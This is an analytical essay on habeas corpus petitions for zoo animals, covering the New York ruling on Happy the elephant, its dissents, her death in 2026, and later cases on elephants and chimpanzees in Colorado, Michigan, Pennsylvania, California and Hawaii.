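Justice Tuitt, who took over the case in the Bronx, heard about twelve hours of argument on three days between September 2019 and January 2020. That February she "regrettably" dismissed the petition because higher courts had already ruled against the chimpanzees. But she called Happy "an intelligent, autonomous being" who "may be entitled to liberty", and she found the arguments for moving her to a sanctuary "extremely persuasive".

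The Nonhuman Rights Project's claim that those rulings did not bind the trial judge is hard to accept, because the First Department's 2017 ruling binds trial judges in the Bronx and the organisation had fought the case's transfer there for months.

The First Department upheld the dismissal in December 2020, warning that personhood for animals would raise "a labyrinth of questions" that judges could not easily settle case by case. The organisation then asked the Court of Appeals, for the fourth time, to hear one of its cases. The request needed votes from two of the seven judges, and the court granted it in May 2021. Judge Fahey, who had doubted the earlier refusals, retired in January 2022, before the court heard argument on 18 May 2022.

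On 14 June 2022 the court ruled against Happy, five to two. Judge Jenny Rivera joined most of Wilson's dissent and wrote her own. Colorado's highest court later ruled much the same way on five elephants at a zoo there.

The two dissenters disagreed about what should happen next. Wilson wanted to send the case back for a trial judge to hear the evidence, and said Happy might lose. Rivera would have ordered the transfer at once, because Tuitt had found Happy autonomous and no higher court had disturbed that finding. Wilson's course was safer because Tuitt's statement that Happy's abilities were "sufficient for common law personhood" is largely a conclusion of law. Tuitt had also never decided whether a move would harm Happy, as the zoo's veterinarian claimed.

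### Why the writ would stop at humans

DiFiore's central argument was that the writ protects humans because they are humans, so an animal's intelligence or capacity for emotion is irrelevant. She pointed to the lack of any precedent, general statements about liberty in earlier habeas cases, and old cases and statutes on the ownership of animals.

Judge Wilson reviewed Chief Judge DiFiore's citations and found no case that had decided whether an animal could seek habeas corpus. The habeas cases refer to restoring "a man" to liberty, but none involved an animal, and nobody reads the phrase as excluding women. In *Mullaly v. People* (1881), one of the ownership cases, the court abandoned an old rule that taking a dog could not be larceny, reasoning that times had changed. Wilson liked this approach, although the change in *Mullaly* strengthened the owner's property right. He also noted that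 the judges in *Pierson v. Post* (1805) twice referred to the "natural liberty" of wild animals. This is weak support for a right, because *Pierson* was a dispute between two hunters over who owned a fox.

Rivera called DiFiore's reasoning circular: humans have a right to liberty because they are humans with a right to liberty. Happy's lawyers had asked the court to reconsider what habeas corpus is for, and DiFiore restated its limit to humans without defending it, although a court can decide what a remedy is for without deriving the answer from a deeper principle. Wilson was more comfortable favouring humans. He wrote that people should have greater rights than elephants "if only because we make the rules", but he thought this left open whether elephants should have any.

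### Somerset and the slavery comparison

The dissenters' stronger argument was historical and relied on *Somerset v. Stewart*, decided in 1772. Charles Steuart had bought James Somerset in Virginia and brought him to England, where Somerset ran away. Steuart had him seized and confined on a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Three abolitionists asked the English court of King's Bench for a writ on Somerset's behalf, which required his captor to state a ground for holding him. The captor answered that Somerset had left his master's service and refused to return. Lord Mansfield, who presided, ruled that this ground was insufficient and freed him. He said slavery was so odious that only positive law, meaning law that some authority has expressly laid down, could support it.

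New York had a similar case, Lemmon. In 1852 Juliet Lemmon stopped in the state on her way from Virginia to Texas with eight people she held as slaves. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker and abolitionist, petitioned for habeas corpus on their behalf. Judge Elijah Paine freed them, and the Court of Appeals upheld his decision in 1860, three years after the US Supreme Court had held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens. Wilson noted that DiFiore had recently praised Paine as "courageous" and "heroic".

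Both dissenters also cited the example of wives, who for most purposes had no legal existence apart from their husbands. Catherine Marsden obtained her release through habeas corpus after her husband lured her to his city with talk of reconciliation and locked her in a hayloft. Rivera also cited Standing Bear, a Native American leader whom a federal court freed in 1879 even though the government argued he was not a person under the law.

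These cases show that a captive can use the writ even when the law treats that captive as property or as not a person. That answers DiFiore's citations on the ownership of animals, but it does not justify extending the writ to Happy, because every captive in the cases was human. DiFiore accepted that judges had used the writ for humans whose rights the law did not yet properly acknowledge. A rule limited to humans fits that history as well as Wilson's rule does, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

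She also objected to the argument itself, writing that moving from enslaved people and abused women and children to an elephant was "an odious comparison with concerning implications". She did not say what the implications were, but Wilson's opinion raises many. He began it with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906. Nearly a quarter of a million people came to see him. African American ministers forced his release, and he later killed himself. The zoo apologised for its treatment of him while Happy's case was under way.

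Wilson said he raised Benga's case because Benga and Happy both suffered greatly from a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good. He knew the comparison was risky because white people had long likened Black people to animals to justify enslaving them, and animal campaigns had made matters worse. He described a PETA display that set a photograph of a lynching beside one of a cow hanging in a slaughterhouse. He proposed saying clearly that animals are not humans and no longer arguing over whether they are persons. Rivera replied to the majority that nobody was equating elephants with enslaved people, and that she was describing who had been able to use the writ.

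That reply is sufficient for the narrow legal point. A lawyer can cite *Somerset* to show that ownership is no defence to a habeas petition without claiming that an elephant resembles James Somerset. But the dissenters sometimes went further. Near the end of his opinion, Wilson wrote that Happy had made the same kind of showing as enslaved people and abused wives and children had made before her. That sentence compares the claims themselves, and a reader may fairly object to it. However, the objection concerns how judges should write about people and does not affect how far the writ extends.

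### A confinement that broke no law

DiFiore also thought the zoo's compliance with the law weighed against Happy's claim, and she objected that the dissenters had not identified any recognised source for a right to liberty.

Wilson answered that judges had often freed captives whose custodians were acting within their legal powers. Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests, because the judges could point to a gap in the custodian's legal authority. Mansfield freed Somerset because no positive law supported the captivity. Judge Paine relied partly on a New York statute that freed enslaved people whose owners brought them into the state. When Lady Rawlinson's husband kidnapped her as she left church, the King's Bench agreed that a husband had coercive power over his wife, but it released her because the couple had signed a deed of separation.

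The case of Anne Bissell supports his argument better. She was six in 1774, when her father used habeas corpus to bring her to court after her mother had fled his mistreatment and taken her along. Mansfield acknowledged that the father had the natural right to custody. But the father was bankrupt and had behaved badly to his wife, so Mansfield did what seemed best for the child, though no rule of the time required it, and sent her to a school where both parents could visit.

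The force of DiFiore's objection largely depends on whether the common law gave Happy a right to liberty. If it did, her confinement would violate that right however many statutes the zoo obeyed, and if it didn't, she would lose anyway. Joe Wills (2022), a law lecturer at Leicester who had submitted a brief for Happy, similarly argued in a case commentary for the *UK Journal of Animal Law* that the statutes DiFiore listed were irrelevant because nobody had claimed a right under them.

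The petitioner, the Nonhuman Rights Project, could have made the objection harder to raise by also arguing cruelty. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, another American group, told the court that keeping Happy alone appeared to violate New York's cruelty statute and that this gave the judges a narrower ground for ruling in her favour. The Nonhuman Rights Project insisted that it was not bringing a welfare case. It wanted a ruling that would also cover elephants in good conditions, and a win on cruelty would have done little for them. If the only aim had been to help Happy, it would have made sense to make both arguments.

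### Transfer or release

DiFiore treated the request for a sanctuary as an admission that Happy had no right to be at liberty, because it sought only a move to a confinement "of slightly different form".

Wills thought it absurd to call the difference between the zoo and the sanctuary slight. The Performing Animal Welfare Society's sanctuary in California, which had offered to take Happy, covers 2,300 acres, and its elephants can forage, bathe and live in groups. Rivera added that Happy could not walk free in New York because people had removed her from her herd as a calf. It would be strange if a custodian could defeat a captive's claim to liberty by having made the captive unable to live free.

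The precedents favour Happy more on whether habeas corpus can be used to seek a transfer rather than release than on any other point. Rivera cited *Dawson v. Smith* (1986), in which the Court of Appeals said that a prisoner may use habeas corpus to seek a move to a different kind of institution. DiFiore cited the same decision to support the rule on immediate release, but did not explain why a zoo and a sanctuary are the same kind of institution. Much earlier, in 1724, the King's Bench debated whether the writ allowed it only to set ten-year-old Frances Howland free, then took her from the woman looking after her and gave her to her uncle.

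Frances was "very unwilling" to go. Her case supports the dissenters on the remedy but raises a difficulty about the right, because a judge who moves a child through habeas corpus decides which custodian is better and may give little weight to the child's own liberty. Wilson also mentioned that Mansfield had used habeas corpus to remove enslaved men from naval service so that they could be returned to their masters. The power to transfer a captive would therefore help an elephant only if the judge used it for her sake.

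### Companies, chickens and ants

Lawyers for animals often point out that companies are legal persons. DiFiore found the comparison useless. In addition to her points about duties and physical confinement, she said that companies are only devices through which humans act. Rivera agreed that nobody can imprison a company, but argued that if judges can protect the constitutional rights of a legal fiction, they can hear an animal's complaint about captivity. The example shows that "legal person" and "human being" are different terms, but it does not help anyone decide which non-humans should have habeas corpus, so it mattered little to either side's argument.

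The dissenting judges, Wilson and Rivera, had much more trouble with the question of which animals would qualify. Wilson proposed considering the evidence about the captive animal, then the evidence about its confinement. Under his test, an elephant who recognises herself in a mirror and lives alone on an acre would get a hearing, but an ant in an ant farm would not, at least on present knowledge. Elephants in the 1,800-acre safari park at San Diego might get a hearing and lose. He excluded domestic animals because breeding has suited them to living with people. Rivera similarly limited her argument to autonomous wild animals.

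DiFiore replied that many farm animals live in far tighter confinement than Happy did. She also complained that Rivera had left "autonomy" undefined. This was not quite fair, because Rivera had quoted the elephant researcher Joyce Poole, who defines it as self-determined behaviour that depends on free choice rather than reflex. But the definition is broad, and New York farming groups that backed the zoo took advantage of this. They told the court that pigs, chickens and horses are also self-aware and autonomous, and that if these traits did not free those animals, they should not free Happy.

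Wills, who wanted Happy to win, conceded that the line between wild and domestic animals is not fully convincing. A pig may need to live near people, but a crate can still prevent it from doing anything it would choose to do. If the writ can move a captive from a harsh confinement to a milder one, domestication is no reason to leave the pig in the crate. Wills still thought that advocates might accept the line for tactical reasons, because it reassures judges. That is a sensible prediction about judges, but in making it Wills conceded much of DiFiore's point that the dissenters had no principle for limiting the writ in the way they wanted.

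### The floodgates

DiFiore predicted that a right to liberty for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" and that even police forces would have to defend petitions over their animals. Wills thought this fear was the real basis of the ruling and that the legal reasons were there to support it.

Wilson argued that habeas corpus proceeds one captive at a time and that common-law judges are used to limiting a principle before it extends too far. He noted that thousands of people were enslaved in England when Mansfield freed Somerset, yet there was no rush for writs. Only two enslaved people gained their freedom in habeas cases the following year, both by settlement. The Lemmon case freed only the eight people named in it. In 2021 Wilson's own court had let a grandmother sue over the shock of her grandchild's death, but it limited the new right to close family members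 who were themselves in danger.

The history is only partly reassuring. Most enslaved people in England had no lawyer and no easy way to reach a judge, while animals in the United States now have several organisations ready to sue for them. The Nonhuman Rights Project had filed a series of cases without winning any, and a victory would presumably have encouraged it to file more. Wilson also wrote that habeas rulings had helped move society towards the reform of madhouses and the abolition of slavery. He cited South Carolina's declaration of secession, in which the state complained that northern states denied slaveholders' property rights, as a sign of the Lemmon case's importance. By his account, then, habeas rulings contributed to very large social upheaval, though in an excellent cause.

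Wilson asked whether people today would disapprove if the old cases had brought a flood of petitions from people held unjustly. They would not, which considerably weakens the floodgates argument. A large number of petitions would burden the courts, but that is a reason to refuse the first one only if most of the others would lack merit. DiFiore assumed that they would. A hearing on Happy's evidence would not have required anyone to free a cow, and it would have given the judges some idea of how difficult such cases are to decide.

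### The legislature's part

DiFiore listed New York's existing laws protecting animals. They punish cruelty, allow trusts for pets, and require divorce judges to consider the best interests of a companion animal. A 2017 law bans elephants from entertainment acts but exempts accredited zoos and sanctuaries. She took these statutes as evidence that the state protects animals without recognizing a right to liberty for them, and she thought judges should not override that approach.

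Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argued that if the law forbids people to torture a dog, the dog has a right not to be tortured, so the legislature had been giving animals rights for a long time. This follows if every duty that protects an individual gives that individual a right. DiFiore answered, correctly, that protection under a statute does not create a common-law right to liberty. Wilson's reading shows that an animal can hold a right, but not that Happy had a right to liberty.

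His argument about the role of judges is better. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the Court of Appeals did not wait for a statute before letting an injured driver sue the manufacturer of a car he had bought from someone else. In the 1830s and 1840s, wives could already obtain habeas corpus against their husbands, while New York's legislators repeatedly refused to give married women control of their own property. If judges had told those wives to go to the legislature instead, the women would have had to seek help from legislators who were already refusing them property rights.

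Rivera also argued that the state constitution bars New York's legislature from curtailing the writ, so the legislature's silence cannot settle who may use it. The 2017 exemption for zoos is the best evidence on DiFiore's side, since it shows that legislators considered elephants and left zoos alone. But the exemption was from a ban on circus acts, so it is weak evidence of what they thought about keeping one elephant by herself for sixteen years.

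### Wilson's weighing test

If Happy had obtained her hearing, Wilson would have had the trial judge weigh the value of keeping her confined against the value of releasing her. The value of confinement would include benefits to Happy, such as good veterinary care, and benefits to the zoo and to society. He thought her captivity had almost no value to the zoo, because it had decided years earlier to give up keeping elephants.

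DiFiore objected that Wilson's test replaces a question of law with a judge's opinion of where an animal would be better off. Wilson replied that judges balance interests every day, and that child custody depends on this same question. The custody analogy supports considering the animal's welfare, but Wilson would also count the captor's gains, and that part of his test needs a separate defense. A judge deciding what is best for a child does not count the child's value to the parent who wants to keep her.

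Happy's claim was strong partly because her zoo no longer wanted elephants. Had she been just as lonely at a zoo that was breeding elephants or making a great deal of money from them, counting the zoo's interests would have weakened her claim. That result is odd, because a right to liberty is supposed to protect its holder against people who find the captivity useful. DiFiore noticed this too, and remarked that such a test does little to relieve the wrongful subjugation of animals, if that is what their captivity is.

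Wills traced the same reasoning to a brief by the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, who held that the right action is the one with the best total outcome for everyone it affects. He worried about how judges would apply it, because welfare laws already forbid "unnecessary" suffering, which requires weighing human benefits against harm to animals, and the human benefits are usually given more weight. Wilson also did not say how large the difference must be before a judge orders a move, or which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Because the zoo's experts predicted serious harm from a transfer, a rule for evenly balanced evidence could have decided Happy's case.

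### Who spoke for Happy

Both sides claimed to know what was good for Happy. The zoo's chief veterinarian, Paul Calle, was among those who swore that a move would harm her. A curator, Patrick Thomas, said she had reacted badly even to short moves within the zoo. According to National Geographic's *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York's highest court rules*, Breheny wrote in 2019 that she was "quite content". These people had watched her for years, but they worked for the institution whose conduct was in question. Distress during a short move is also weak evidence of how an elephant would feel after a year in a new place.

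The Nonhuman Rights Project had the support of eminent scientists, but they knew mostly about other elephants. Its stated mission is to win rights for animals, so it wanted a precedent as well as help for Happy, and it preferred a sanctuary it had chosen. The sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity may quarrel, so a transfer might not have brought her any company. Rivera was certain that Happy was "anything but happy", but her description of how Happy stood and swayed came from an article in *The Atlantic*.

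Happy's lawyers argued mainly that she was autonomous, able to direct her own life, so it is a little surprising that the dispute was entirely about what other people thought best for her. There were alternatives in the old habeas cases. In the 1670s, Chief Justice Hale had a teenager named Bridget Hyde brought to court. Her stepfather and a man who said he was her husband both claimed her there, and Hale told her to choose between them. In the eighteenth century, a doctor examined Deborah D'Vebre in the madhouse where her husband had put her and found no reason to keep her there, and she went free.

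A judge could not have put Hale's question to Happy in words, but could have asked an independent expert to examine her, watch how she behaved near Patty, and report on how elephants of her age had fared after similar moves. That would have left plenty of room for error, though less than relying on the parties' own witnesses. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so no judge needed such a report.

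### After the ruling

Happy stayed at the zoo. In the summer of 2024 she was out of public view for about ten weeks, according to *Happy the Elephant Dead after 20 Years of Solitude* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Born Free USA. The zoo said she was choosing to stay inside. Campaigners feared that she was ill or that the zoo was shutting her in.

Happy was euthanized on 26 May 2026, aged 55. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *At 55 years old, Happy was euthanized following hospice care* (2026) attributed the decision to worsening conditions of old age. The news agency AP (2026) reported that she had shown signs of failing kidneys or liver, and that a necropsy found arthritis and large, inoperable tumours of the uterus. The zoo said no examination or scan could have found the tumours while she was alive.

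Happy's arthritis and long life gave each side some support. Poole had warned that confinement can cause arthritis in elephants, but Happy lived ten years longer than the median for Asian elephants in American zoos, which is about 45. Her case alone cannot show what caused the arthritis, and she could have lived a long time without being content. *One elephant left at Bronx Zoo following death of another elephant* (Speciale, 2026) quotes Craig Piper, the zoo's interim director, as saying she had had "a good, long life". Christopher Berry, the Nonhuman Rights Project's executive director, said people would remember her as the elephant who "opened the courtroom doors" to animals' legal rights (Fortune, 2026).

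Piper also told AP that Happy had chosen to spend her last weeks in a barn and yard away from visitors. The zoo's staff were evidently willing to infer what she wanted from where she went. But she could choose only between the places the zoo opened to her, so her preference for the barn over the exhibit does not show whether she would have preferred a sanctuary.

Patty, aged 57, is now the Bronx Zoo's only elephant. In 2006 the Wildlife Conservation Society said it might move its last elephant to another zoo if the circumstances were right. In the society's July statement, *The Future of Patty an Asian Elephant at WCSs Bronx Zoo* (2026), Piper said the question was "What is best for Patty". The zoo will decide that, and after the ruling in Happy's case nobody can use habeas corpus in New York to challenge its decision.

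## American state courts since 2022: Colorado, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Hawaii

New York's ruling on Happy did not bind courts elsewhere, and the Nonhuman Rights Project took the same argument to judges in five other states. None of them has heard evidence on whether an animal's confinement is justified, though the cases stopped at different stages before that point.

| State | Captives | How far the petition got | Latest step |
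|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Five elephants | Trial judge found that elephants have no standing | Supreme Court agreed, January 2025 |
| Michigan | Seven chimpanzees | Trial judge refused to make the zoo answer | Supreme Court declined the appeal, July 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Five elephants | Zoo had to answer, then won on a motion to dismiss | Superior Court agreed, October 2026 |
| California | Two elephants | Zoo moved them before a judge could act | Trial court held that the writ is for humans only |
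| Hawaii | Two elephants | City won on a motion to dismiss | Supreme Court heard argument, November 2026 |

### Colorado reads its statute

The Colorado petition was for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Judge Eric Bentley, a trial judge in El Paso County, dismissed it in December 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado Supreme Court considers whether habeas petition can free zoo elephants*. He held that elephants have no standing to bring a habeas petition, and added that their confinement would not be unlawful even if they did have standing. He reached that second point, which goes to the merits, without hearing evidence.

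Bentley thought the organisation had made a persuasive case that elephants deserve treatment befitting the dignity of their species, but said it should seek this from the legislature. He also refused to make the organisation pay the zoo's legal fees, because it had tried in good faith to establish a new theory of law. That refusal matters a good deal to the organisation, which keeps losing such cases.

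The Colorado Supreme Court heard the appeal in October 2024. According to ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?*, Justice Melissa Hart asked "How do I know when it stops?" and wondered whether people's pets might come next. In January 2025 the court held that the word "person" in the state's habeas statute does not include an elephant. Because it decided the case on the statute's wording, it could leave the question of other species to the legislature. The court also repeated the objection from Happy's case that a sanctuary is only another form of confinement.

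The ruling is easy to defend as a reading of the word, but it settles the matter only if the statute is the whole law on habeas corpus. The Nonhuman Rights Project's lawyers say it isn't, because judges created the common-law writ and can still extend it. Judges in Michigan addressed that argument directly.

### Michigan, Blackstone and the chimpanzees

The Michigan case concerned seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo, where Tommy had died. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked a trial judge to order the zoo to justify holding them. It alleged that the zoo kept the chimpanzees indoors all winter, and that one of them, Louie, had lived alone for at least half his life and had posed for photographs with visitors while chained to a leash. The judge held that chimpanzees are not persons under the state's court rule on habeas corpus and refused to issue the order, so the zoo never had to respond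 to the allegations.

The Court of Appeals upheld the refusal on 17 October 2025. The judges held that a petitioner who loses a habeas case in the trial court can appeal as of right, which should help human captives. In deciding the chimpanzees' status, they relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. Michigan's constitution keeps English common law in force until it is changed. Blackstone divided persons into natural ones, meaning humans, and artificial ones, such as companies. He defined property as a man's "sole and despotic dominion" over external things, and he traced human dominion over animals to the Book of Genesis. The judges concluded that the common law classed animals as things. They also cited two nineteenth-century Michigan cases, one on the right to take wild creatures for food and the other on dogs as property.

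The Michigan judges then considered whether to update the common law. They said that only the state's Supreme Court could make so large a change, and that they would have declined to make it anyway. In their view, a person must be able to give up some natural liberty and obey the community's laws in exchange, and a chimpanzee cannot do this. A New York court used the same argument against Tommy in 2014. The argument has the same problem in both states, because newborn children cannot obey laws either but are still legal persons.

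On 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, saying only that it was not persuaded that it should review the questions. A top court is free to choose its cases, but the result is awkward because the lower court had said that only the Supreme Court could change the law.

Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented from the Michigan Supreme Court's order declining to hear the appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Hers is the only opinion attached to the order. She wanted the court to take the case because she doubted the lower-court reasoning and thought the law might need to change as scientists learn more about animals, but she did not say that the chimpanzees should win.

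Welch first questioned whether Blackstone's reading of Genesis is a sound basis for Michigan law today. Three scholars, Andrew Linzey, Clair Linzey and Amanda Muskat, had told the court that "despotic" was Blackstone's own addition to the text and that many theologians take "dominion" to mean care. Welch also recalled that the federal government had used the idea of dominion to justify the conquest of Native American nations. These criticisms of Blackstone's theology do little to weaken his account of English law. The appeals court relied on him to show that English judges treated animals as property, and they did so whatever Genesis means.

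Her reply to the two Michigan cases is more useful. They settle how people come to own wild animals and dogs. They do not settle whether an owned animal can ever obtain a writ of habeas corpus, because nobody in either case had asked.

Welch's strongest argument was about the social contract. She cited a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who raised the same objection as the philosophers in Tommy's and Kiko's cases, and added that Hobbes himself saw that his reasoning would deny rights to many humans. Welch wrote that the appeals court's test would prevent people too young or too ill to make their own decisions from using habeas corpus, and that such logic "must, of course, fail". A defender of the ruling could instead use DiFiore's version of the argument, which counts the capacities of the human species as a whole. Welch did not address that version,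 though nothing in the passages she quoted shows that the appeals court relied on it.

She described the evidence about chimpanzees' minds as "seemingly undisputed". The zoo had not disputed it, at least partly because the trial judge had excused it from doing so. She also retold a story from the organisation's papers about Bruno, a chimpanzee caged at a biomedical facility, whom researchers had trained in sign language. When Dr Mark Bodamer asked in signs for his name, Bruno answered "key out", then signed "out" several more times. The story comes from a collection of recollections about captive chimpanzees, and Bruno was not one of the seven. Outsiders have to guess what a captive animal wants, which was a difficulty throughout Happy's case, but Bruno's signs reduced the guesswork a little.

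On 6 August the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider. Michigan's rule requires a "palpable error", which is hard to show when the supposed error is a refusal to hear a case. *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) mostly expands on Welch's dissent, but it adds a good Michigan precedent. In *Montgomery v. Stephan* (1960), the same court abandoned a rule that let husbands, but not wives, claim damages for the loss of an injured spouse's companionship. That rule also relied on Blackstone, in his account of married women's inferior status, and the judges called the long line of cases following him a monument to "worn-out precedent". The comparison is limited, because nobody doubted in 1960 that a wife could bring some kind of lawsuit, but it shows that Michigan's judges have not always felt bound by Blackstone's ideas about legal status.

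The motion also objected to the growing influence of the appeals court's opinion. The opinion is published, so it binds Michigan's trial judges. A Hawaii court had also relied on it, and lawyers opposing the elephants' case in Pittsburgh had cited it in their briefs. It is unclear whether the Michigan Supreme Court has acted on the motion.

### Pennsylvania and the law of chattels

In January 2026, the petitioner in Pennsylvania obtained an order to show cause, which the Michigan judge had refused to issue. The order required the Pittsburgh Zoo to justify holding five elephants, Angeline, Savanna, Tasha, Victoria and Zuri. The zoo moved to dismiss the case, and Judge Mary McGinley granted the motion in February.

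The organisation's lawyers had argued, as they have since their New York litigation, that a judge should wait until the hearing on the merits to decide who is a person. This makes some sense, because their evidence about elephants' minds is meant to show why an elephant should count as one. McGinley disagreed. She thought the question went to standing and to whether there was a prima facie case, and that a judge can settle both as matters of law before anyone testifies. The order to show cause therefore extended the case by a few weeks and led to an argument in court.

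McGinley then turned to the statute, which lets anyone apply on behalf of "any person" restrained of liberty in the state. The statute does not define "person", so she used the definition in Pennsylvania's general act on interpreting statutes, which "includes" companies, trusts, estates, most government bodies and natural persons. She took "natural person" to mean a human being, citing two dictionaries. The general definition fits habeas corpus poorly, since estates and trusts cannot be physically confined, and a list introduced by "includes" may not be complete. But it is hard to read the definition as including elephants. McGinley also said that courts in many other places had refused to extend the common-law category of persons beyond humans, so the petition would do no better without the statute. She called the elephants "extraordinary nonhumans" and the organisation's goal laudable.

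On 5 October 2026 the Superior Court, an intermediate appeals court, took the appeal off its list for oral argument and adopted McGinley's opinion as its own. In a few introductory sentences to *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Judge Kunselman (2026) described the elephants as "certain chattels that the Zoo owns", meaning movable property, and wrote: "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ."

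Kunselman's sentence is wrong as a general statement about habeas corpus. The slaveholders in *Somerset* and *Lemmon* also said that they owned the captives, and the judges still freed the captives. Kunselman presumably had only animals in mind, but her sentence gives a different reason from the opinion it introduces. McGinley never relied on ownership. She read the statute to cover only persons, so an elephant that nobody owned would also lose. If ownership were the obstacle, a wild elephant held by someone with no title to it might have a claim. Because the court marked the decision as non-precedential, newspapers will probably quote the sentence more than later courts will.

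### Moving the captives in California

In 2025 the Los Angeles Zoo closed its elephant exhibit, which left it with two elephants, Billy, aged 40, and Tina, aged 59. The zoo planned to send them to a zoo in Tulsa, Oklahoma, but campaigners wanted them to go to a sanctuary. The Nonhuman Rights Project hurried to file a habeas petition in Los Angeles County, and by the next morning the zoo had announced that the elephants were in Tulsa.

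This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026), an opinion article by a former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor, who both favour such petitions. The article does not claim that the zoo moved the elephants to escape the court. The zoo had already announced the move, and given the distance from Los Angeles to Tulsa, the elephants may well have been on the road when the lawyers filed. The court later ruled that the petition would not have stopped the move, because in California habeas corpus is available only to humans.

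American law protects people against this manoeuvre. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government had moved Mitsuye Endo, an interned Japanese American, from a camp in California to one in Utah while her habeas case was under way. The US Supreme Court held that the California court could still decide the case. The old form of the writ, which requires a custodian to produce the captive in court, also makes it harder to send the captive away.

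That protection depends on the captive being someone who can use the writ, which is what the parties dispute in the animal cases. A judge who thinks an animal obviously can't use it has little reason to order the custodian to wait. But the custodian can move the animal while the question is open, and the move is hard to undo. The petitioner would next have to go to a court in Oklahoma, under Oklahoma's statutes and precedents. Its case for a sanctuary would also be weaker on the facts. The Bronx Zoo's staff had argued that a transfer would endanger Happy, and a zoo could argue more strongly against a second move for a 59-year-old elephant who has just travelled halfway across the country.

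A short order keeping the animal where it is would avoid this without deciding anything about personhood. A New York court issued one for Tommy during his first appeal, before it ruled against him. The drawbacks are that the zoo may have already booked the crates, and that an exhibit that is closing may be a bad place to wait. If the judge hears the case within a week or two, these drawbacks are small compared with the risk that a decision will come too late to matter.

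### Two elephants in Honolulu

The Honolulu case is the second of the five, after Colorado's, to be argued before a state's highest court. The elephants Mari, about 51, and Vaigai, about ten years younger, were born in the wild in India. Mari came to Honolulu in 1982 as a gift arranged through Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and Vaigai followed in 1992. They have lived together since then in an exhibit of about an acre and a half. The city owns the zoo and is their custodian, so nobody can object that the writ does not reach private owners, as a California court did over the elephants in Fresno.

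Jake Davis, one of the petitioner's lawyers, said that the zoo's ground is too hard for the elephants' feet, that there is too little shade and that busy streets are too close, according to WTOP News' *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026). The zoo lost its accreditation in 2016, when it was short of money. In a statement, its director, John Berry, said staff were committed to exceptional care and mentioned a project to refresh and expand the exhibit, but the city then withdrew the part about the project.

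No judge has heard any of this as evidence. The organisation petitioned in 2023 for a hearing at which the city would have to show why the elephants should not go to an accredited sanctuary. The city moved to dismiss, and the trial judge, Gary Chang, granted the motion. Final judgment came in March 2024.

### A statute against a common-law writ

On 28 January 2026 a panel of three judges on Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal without hearing oral argument. Presiding Judge Keith Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, stated three holdings:

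1. Elephants are not "persons" under chapter 660 of the state's statutes, which lets judges issue the writ where "persons are unlawfully restrained of their liberty".
2. Chapter 660 supersedes the common-law writ.
3. The common-law writ applied only to persons anyway.

The first argument is the most secure. The organisation had argued that "person" in the statute is a placeholder with no meaning of its own, and Hiraoka replied that judges must give every word in a statute some effect if they can. He also pointed to other Hawaii laws that clearly distinguish persons from animals, such as one that punishes anybody who endangers a person by frightening a horse. In 1980 the same court refused to treat a dolphin as "any other person" when a man charged with theft claimed that he had acted to prevent a greater harm. The other laws show how Hawaii's legislators use the word, though the organisation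 might still say that those laws served other purposes. Nobody has produced a Hawaii law that uses "person" to cover an animal.

The second holding matters more because it determines who has the power to make habeas corpus available to an elephant. New York's highest court had treated its own statute as procedural, which left judges free to extend the writ. If chapter 660 has replaced the common-law writ, Hawaii's judges cannot do the same.

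Hiraoka based his argument for displacement on a rule from 1883, when Hawaii was still a kingdom, that a complete statutory remedy replaces the common-law one. To show that chapter 660 is complete, he said that the common-law writ had also covered only persons, so the statute excludes no one the writ had covered.

This makes the second holding depend on the third, although he presented the third as an independent reason. If the common-law writ can apply to an elephant, as the organisation argues, then chapter 660 provides less than the common law did. It is therefore not a complete remedy, and the rule of 1883 does not support the claim that chapter 660 replaced the older writ. The city would need some other reason, for example that the legislators meant chapter 660 to be the only remedy regardless of what it left out.

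The third holding has little support. Hiraoka cited an 1869 Hawaii decision that described the writ as designed to release "persons" from illegal confinement, but there is no sign that anyone had asked the judges in that case about animals. To support the claim that "persons" at common law meant humans, with animals treated as property, he cited the Michigan opinion that had relied on Blackstone. The Michigan judges' historical account, which their own Supreme Court declined to review, therefore became part of Hawaii law within about three months.

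The other two judges, Clyde Wadsworth and Kimberly Guidry, agreed with the result in a separate opinion. Wadsworth wrote that they did not dispute the "evolving understanding" of elephants as intelligent creatures, and that they might sympathise with Mari and Vaigai. He rejected the organisation's claim that chapter 660 governs only procedure while the common law supplies the right to liberty, because habeas corpus is itself a procedure for securing liberty.

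That reply proves less than he wanted. If the writ only enforces rights that come from somewhere else, a statute about the writ does not determine who holds those rights, though it may well limit who can use the writ. An elephant in Hawaii could then have a common-law right to liberty but no writ to enforce it, and her lawyers would have to look for another kind of lawsuit.

Wadsworth also considered the clause in Hawaii's constitution that forbids suspension of the writ except in rebellion or invasion and leaves any suspension to the legislature. He saw nothing in it that defines the writ more broadly than chapter 660 does. In Happy's case, Judge Rivera had given much more weight to the New York constitution's protection of the writ.

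In a footnote, Hiraoka quoted Colorado's highest court on the objection that a sanctuary is only another place of confinement. His colleagues described the request differently. According to Wadsworth, the petition asked for a move to a sanctuary in the United States or Brazil, or to a "rewilding" facility in Asia. The objection is harder to apply to a rewilding facility, and a hearing would have established whether that option was realistic for two elephants who have lived in Honolulu for more than thirty years.

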